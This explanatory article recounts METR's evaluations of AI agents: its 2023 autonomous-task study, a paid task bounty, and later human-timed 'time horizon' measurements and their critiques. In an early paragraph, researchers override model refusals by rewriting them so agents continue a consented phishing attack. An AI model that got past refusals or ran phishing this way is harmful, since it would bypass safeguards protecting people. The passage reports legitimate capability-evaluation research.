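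Later that year the team published a more systematic test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They connected versions of GPT-4 and Claude to programs that let them run code and, in most cases, browse the web. The four resulting agents each attempted 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target.

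People had a much smaller role in these tests than in the 2022 game. They prepared the tasks, watched the runs and graded the results, but generally did not help the agents. They stepped in to simulate actions that could affect the real world, to deal with faults in the tools and to override refusals. When a model wrote "I cannot complete this task", an overseer changed this to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. The researchers did this because they wanted to know whether the agents were able to do the tasks. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, they overrode ten refusals. The agent still researched the wrong person, made an unconvincing login page and got stuck trying to put it online.

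The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the easier tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to survive and copy themselves in the real world, but that the tests could not rule this out for near-future agents. Better supporting software or fine-tuning might make a large difference. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, apparently helped by training OpenAI had given it for other purposes.

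In 2023, ARC Evals still listed finding new security flaws as something AI would probably be able to do at some point. METR has since removed this from its list of future abilities, noting that AI systems can now do it.

The work still needed people after the move to real tools. In December 2023, under its new name, METR advertised for a Human Data Lead in *metr is hiring* and called high-quality feedback on how agents behave a key bottleneck.

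## The 2023 task bounties and the use of people to measure difficulty

In the same month, METR began offering outsiders money to write its tests. Its 2023 report had used only 12 tasks, and METR now wanted enough to form a nearly continuous scale of difficulty. If the tasks ranged fairly evenly from easy to very hard, scores should rise gradually as agents improved, and METR could extrapolate from them. If there were a gap in the middle, agents might seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

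### A call for difficult bugs

Barnes, Kinniment and Lin (2023), in *Send us example gnarly bugs*, asked LessWrong readers on 10 December for 10 to 30 software projects that each contained a very stubborn bug. Each bug had to take an experienced programmer at least 6 hours to solve, and ideally more than 20. METR paid contributors $60 an hour, or $200 in total if that was greater, to put a project into its format. Barnes wanted bugs that somebody had already solved, so that METR could estimate how hard they were.

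One commenter doubted that a bug has a single difficulty, writing that many bugs are almost impossible to diagnose for somebody who has never seen that kind before and trivial for somebody who has. Another reader described a program they wrote early in their career, which worked in testing but crashed after about an hour on the company's server. They needed about a month to find the cause. A shared library was choosing the same 100 "random" file names every time, and the program crashed once it had used them all. The test computers deleted the files at each restart, so the program never ran out of names in testing. A programmer who had seen this fault before might have found it in an afternoon.

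Barnes explained that the 6 hours referred to a randomly selected engineer earning $100 to $200 an hour, who knew the programming language but had not written the code and was not an expert in the faulty part. She also asked for ideas for a more universal measure, because it was "not great for our purposes" if difficulty varied wildly between people with the same qualifications on paper. If one qualified engineer needs 2 hours for a bug and another needs 20, a 6-hour estimate is wrong for both. Nobody in the thread suggested a more universal measure.

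### From an idea to a working task

A broader request, METR's *Bounty*, followed a week later. Barnes and Megan Kinniment wanted tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general computer work. One of their examples was to build a web app for an obscure variant of a well-known board game. A contributor who had thought of this task would have gone through the following steps:

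1. The contributor submits the idea. If METR turns it into a full specification, they get a 10% chance of $200, worth $20 on average.
2. They write a specification, for which METR pays $200 if it likes the result. It sets out the agent's instructions, files and internet access, the steps and likely sticking points, the scoring, and how long a person would take.
3. They build the task as code that sets up a virtual computer for the agent and, ideally, scores the result. The board-game app might have to load any position, so that a scorer can quickly check the unusual rules.
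4. Somebody else does a trial run, knowing nothing about the task except its instructions. This tester works at a normal pace, over several days if necessary, and logs their progress about every 30 minutes. They stop the clock for breaks and for writing notes.
5. The contributor documents the task with a step-by-step solution, a scoring guide and at least five sample results of varying quality. They also describe the trial run, including the tester's skill level, the time taken and anything the tester found confusing.

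From February 2024, METR's base price for a finished task was three times the cost of paying a person to do it. If an engineer earning $100 an hour would need 10 hours, the contributor got $3,000. A task might earn a 50% bonus, raising that $3,000 to $4,500, if it tested an important ability METR had not covered well, was easy to set up and was unlikely to be in a model's training data. METR later switched to a flat rate of at least $300 per hour of human work. METR didn't count time spent waiting for a computer, and could pay less for repeated steps or for parts that nobody had tested.

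Because METR paid by the hour of human work, and contributors found their own testers and could share the bounty with them, both might gain from a slow trial run. METR at first limited this incentive by stating the price when it approved the specification. Later it set the hours at its own discretion, using the contributor's trial run, one of its own, or both.

### What could spoil a task

METR considered quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions. An agent might fail because the instructions were ambiguous, a file was missing or the scoring program rejected a correct answer in a slightly different format. It might also succeed through a shortcut the author had overlooked. In each case, the score would be a poor measure of the agent's ability.

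A trial run can expose many of these faults because the tester doesn't know what the author meant. If testers build a working board game and score zero, the scoring is probably wrong. If they finish a 10-hour task in 20 minutes, they may have found a shortcut. Their notes also show where they had to guess what the instructions meant. But testers didn't yet work on exactly the same virtual computer as the agent, so a trial run could miss faults in the agent's setup.

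A human tester also can't show whether a model has already seen the solution in its training data. METR therefore told contributors to keep tasks and solutions off the public web and to turn off their ChatGPT history while working on them. It considered GPT-4's failure to recall a solution a good sign but not sufficient, since a later model might remember more. One commenter argued that somebody would post a solution once METR published a paper about the task. Barnes replied that METR would probably not release full details of every task.

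The need for secrecy put off at least one promising contributor, a writer of puzzles for D&D.Sci, a series of data-analysis games on LessWrong. The writer had offered to let METR try an unpublished puzzle before its release. Barnes asked what it would cost to keep the puzzle off the public web permanently. The writer refused, saying it "would just be too sad" to take a game meant for people and use it only to test AI. Barnes suggested emailing the puzzle to interested players instead. She also said METR might want 10 custom puzzles, or perhaps 50 if they were varied enough, at about $1,000 for each extra one at that scale.

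### Tests without people in them

In 2022, contractors had acted as the websites and other parts of the world that a model interacted with. The 2023 bounty favoured tasks that didn't need people to do this or to oversee the run, though METR would accept a very good task that required oversight. One of its examples of a bad task was a cybercrime scenario in which a simulated victim has to respond to the model in particular ways.

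A reader proposed a game in which players name something in a category, such as things found in a kitchen, and score by matching each other's answers. The reader asked whether the opponents should be people or AI. METR preferred to start with programs. People could then play against the same programs, and METR could judge the agent's score by comparing it with theirs.

This made tests easier to repeat but made it harder to test abilities that had worried Barnes's team from the start, such as talking a stranger into handing over a password. METR suggested testing some of these indirectly, for instance by having an agent defend against an attack.

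The new work also required more programming skill than the earlier calls had. When someone who had read the bounty and knew some Python got stuck on the software for running tasks, METR replied that it probably didn't have time to walk them through it.

### The end of the bounty

Barnes was still recruiting in 2024. She told Filan that more tasks would help METR build "a better y-axis", and that it also needed people to test tasks and set human baselines. She invited people to get in touch if they wanted their performance on a task to "be the last bastion of human superiority over models".

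METR stopped accepting new submissions on 18 November 2024. It had paid out more than $100,000, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for contributors. At $300 an hour, $100,000 buys about 330 hours of tasks, or 33 tasks of 10 hours each, and fewer if some of the money went on specifications and bonuses. METR did not say how many submissions it had received or accepted.

METR's *Pausing the Bounty* announced an indefinite pause without giving a reason. Barnes had earlier commented on the bounty's puzzle thread that she expected to want more tasks for at least another year or two. METR still asked for ideas and offered contract work developing tasks, so it hadn't lost interest in outside help. It may have found contractors easier to manage, since people who build many tasks learn the format and the usual mistakes.

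### Timing skilled people

By 2025, METR was measuring AI mainly in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it about half the time. To find the length of most tasks, METR hires people to try them with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 20, the geometric mean is about 6.3 hours. METR then fits a curve to a model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

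The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the 2025 study, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Excluding a set of very short tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

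METR left failed attempts out of its times because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if a capable engineer works for 8 hours without finishing, the task probably takes longer than 8 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The differences between people that Barnes had worried about in 2023 matter even more, because a systematic error as large as the typical spread between them would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more secure than any one model's horizon. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

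The people's motivation is also in dispute. METR has played down its data on their success rates because they had little incentive to finish long tasks, while *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with those rates anyway. Such comparisons can be extremely unstable. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same author calculated that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long for experts, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work in their regular job.

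Human time over part of the scale is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need increases from 2 minutes to 30.

By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cost is an obvious obstacle, since timing three engineers at $100 an hour on a single 40-hour task would cost $12,000, even if all three finished. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) declined to take her METR colleagues' 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because so few long tasks had been timed. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that measurements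 above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
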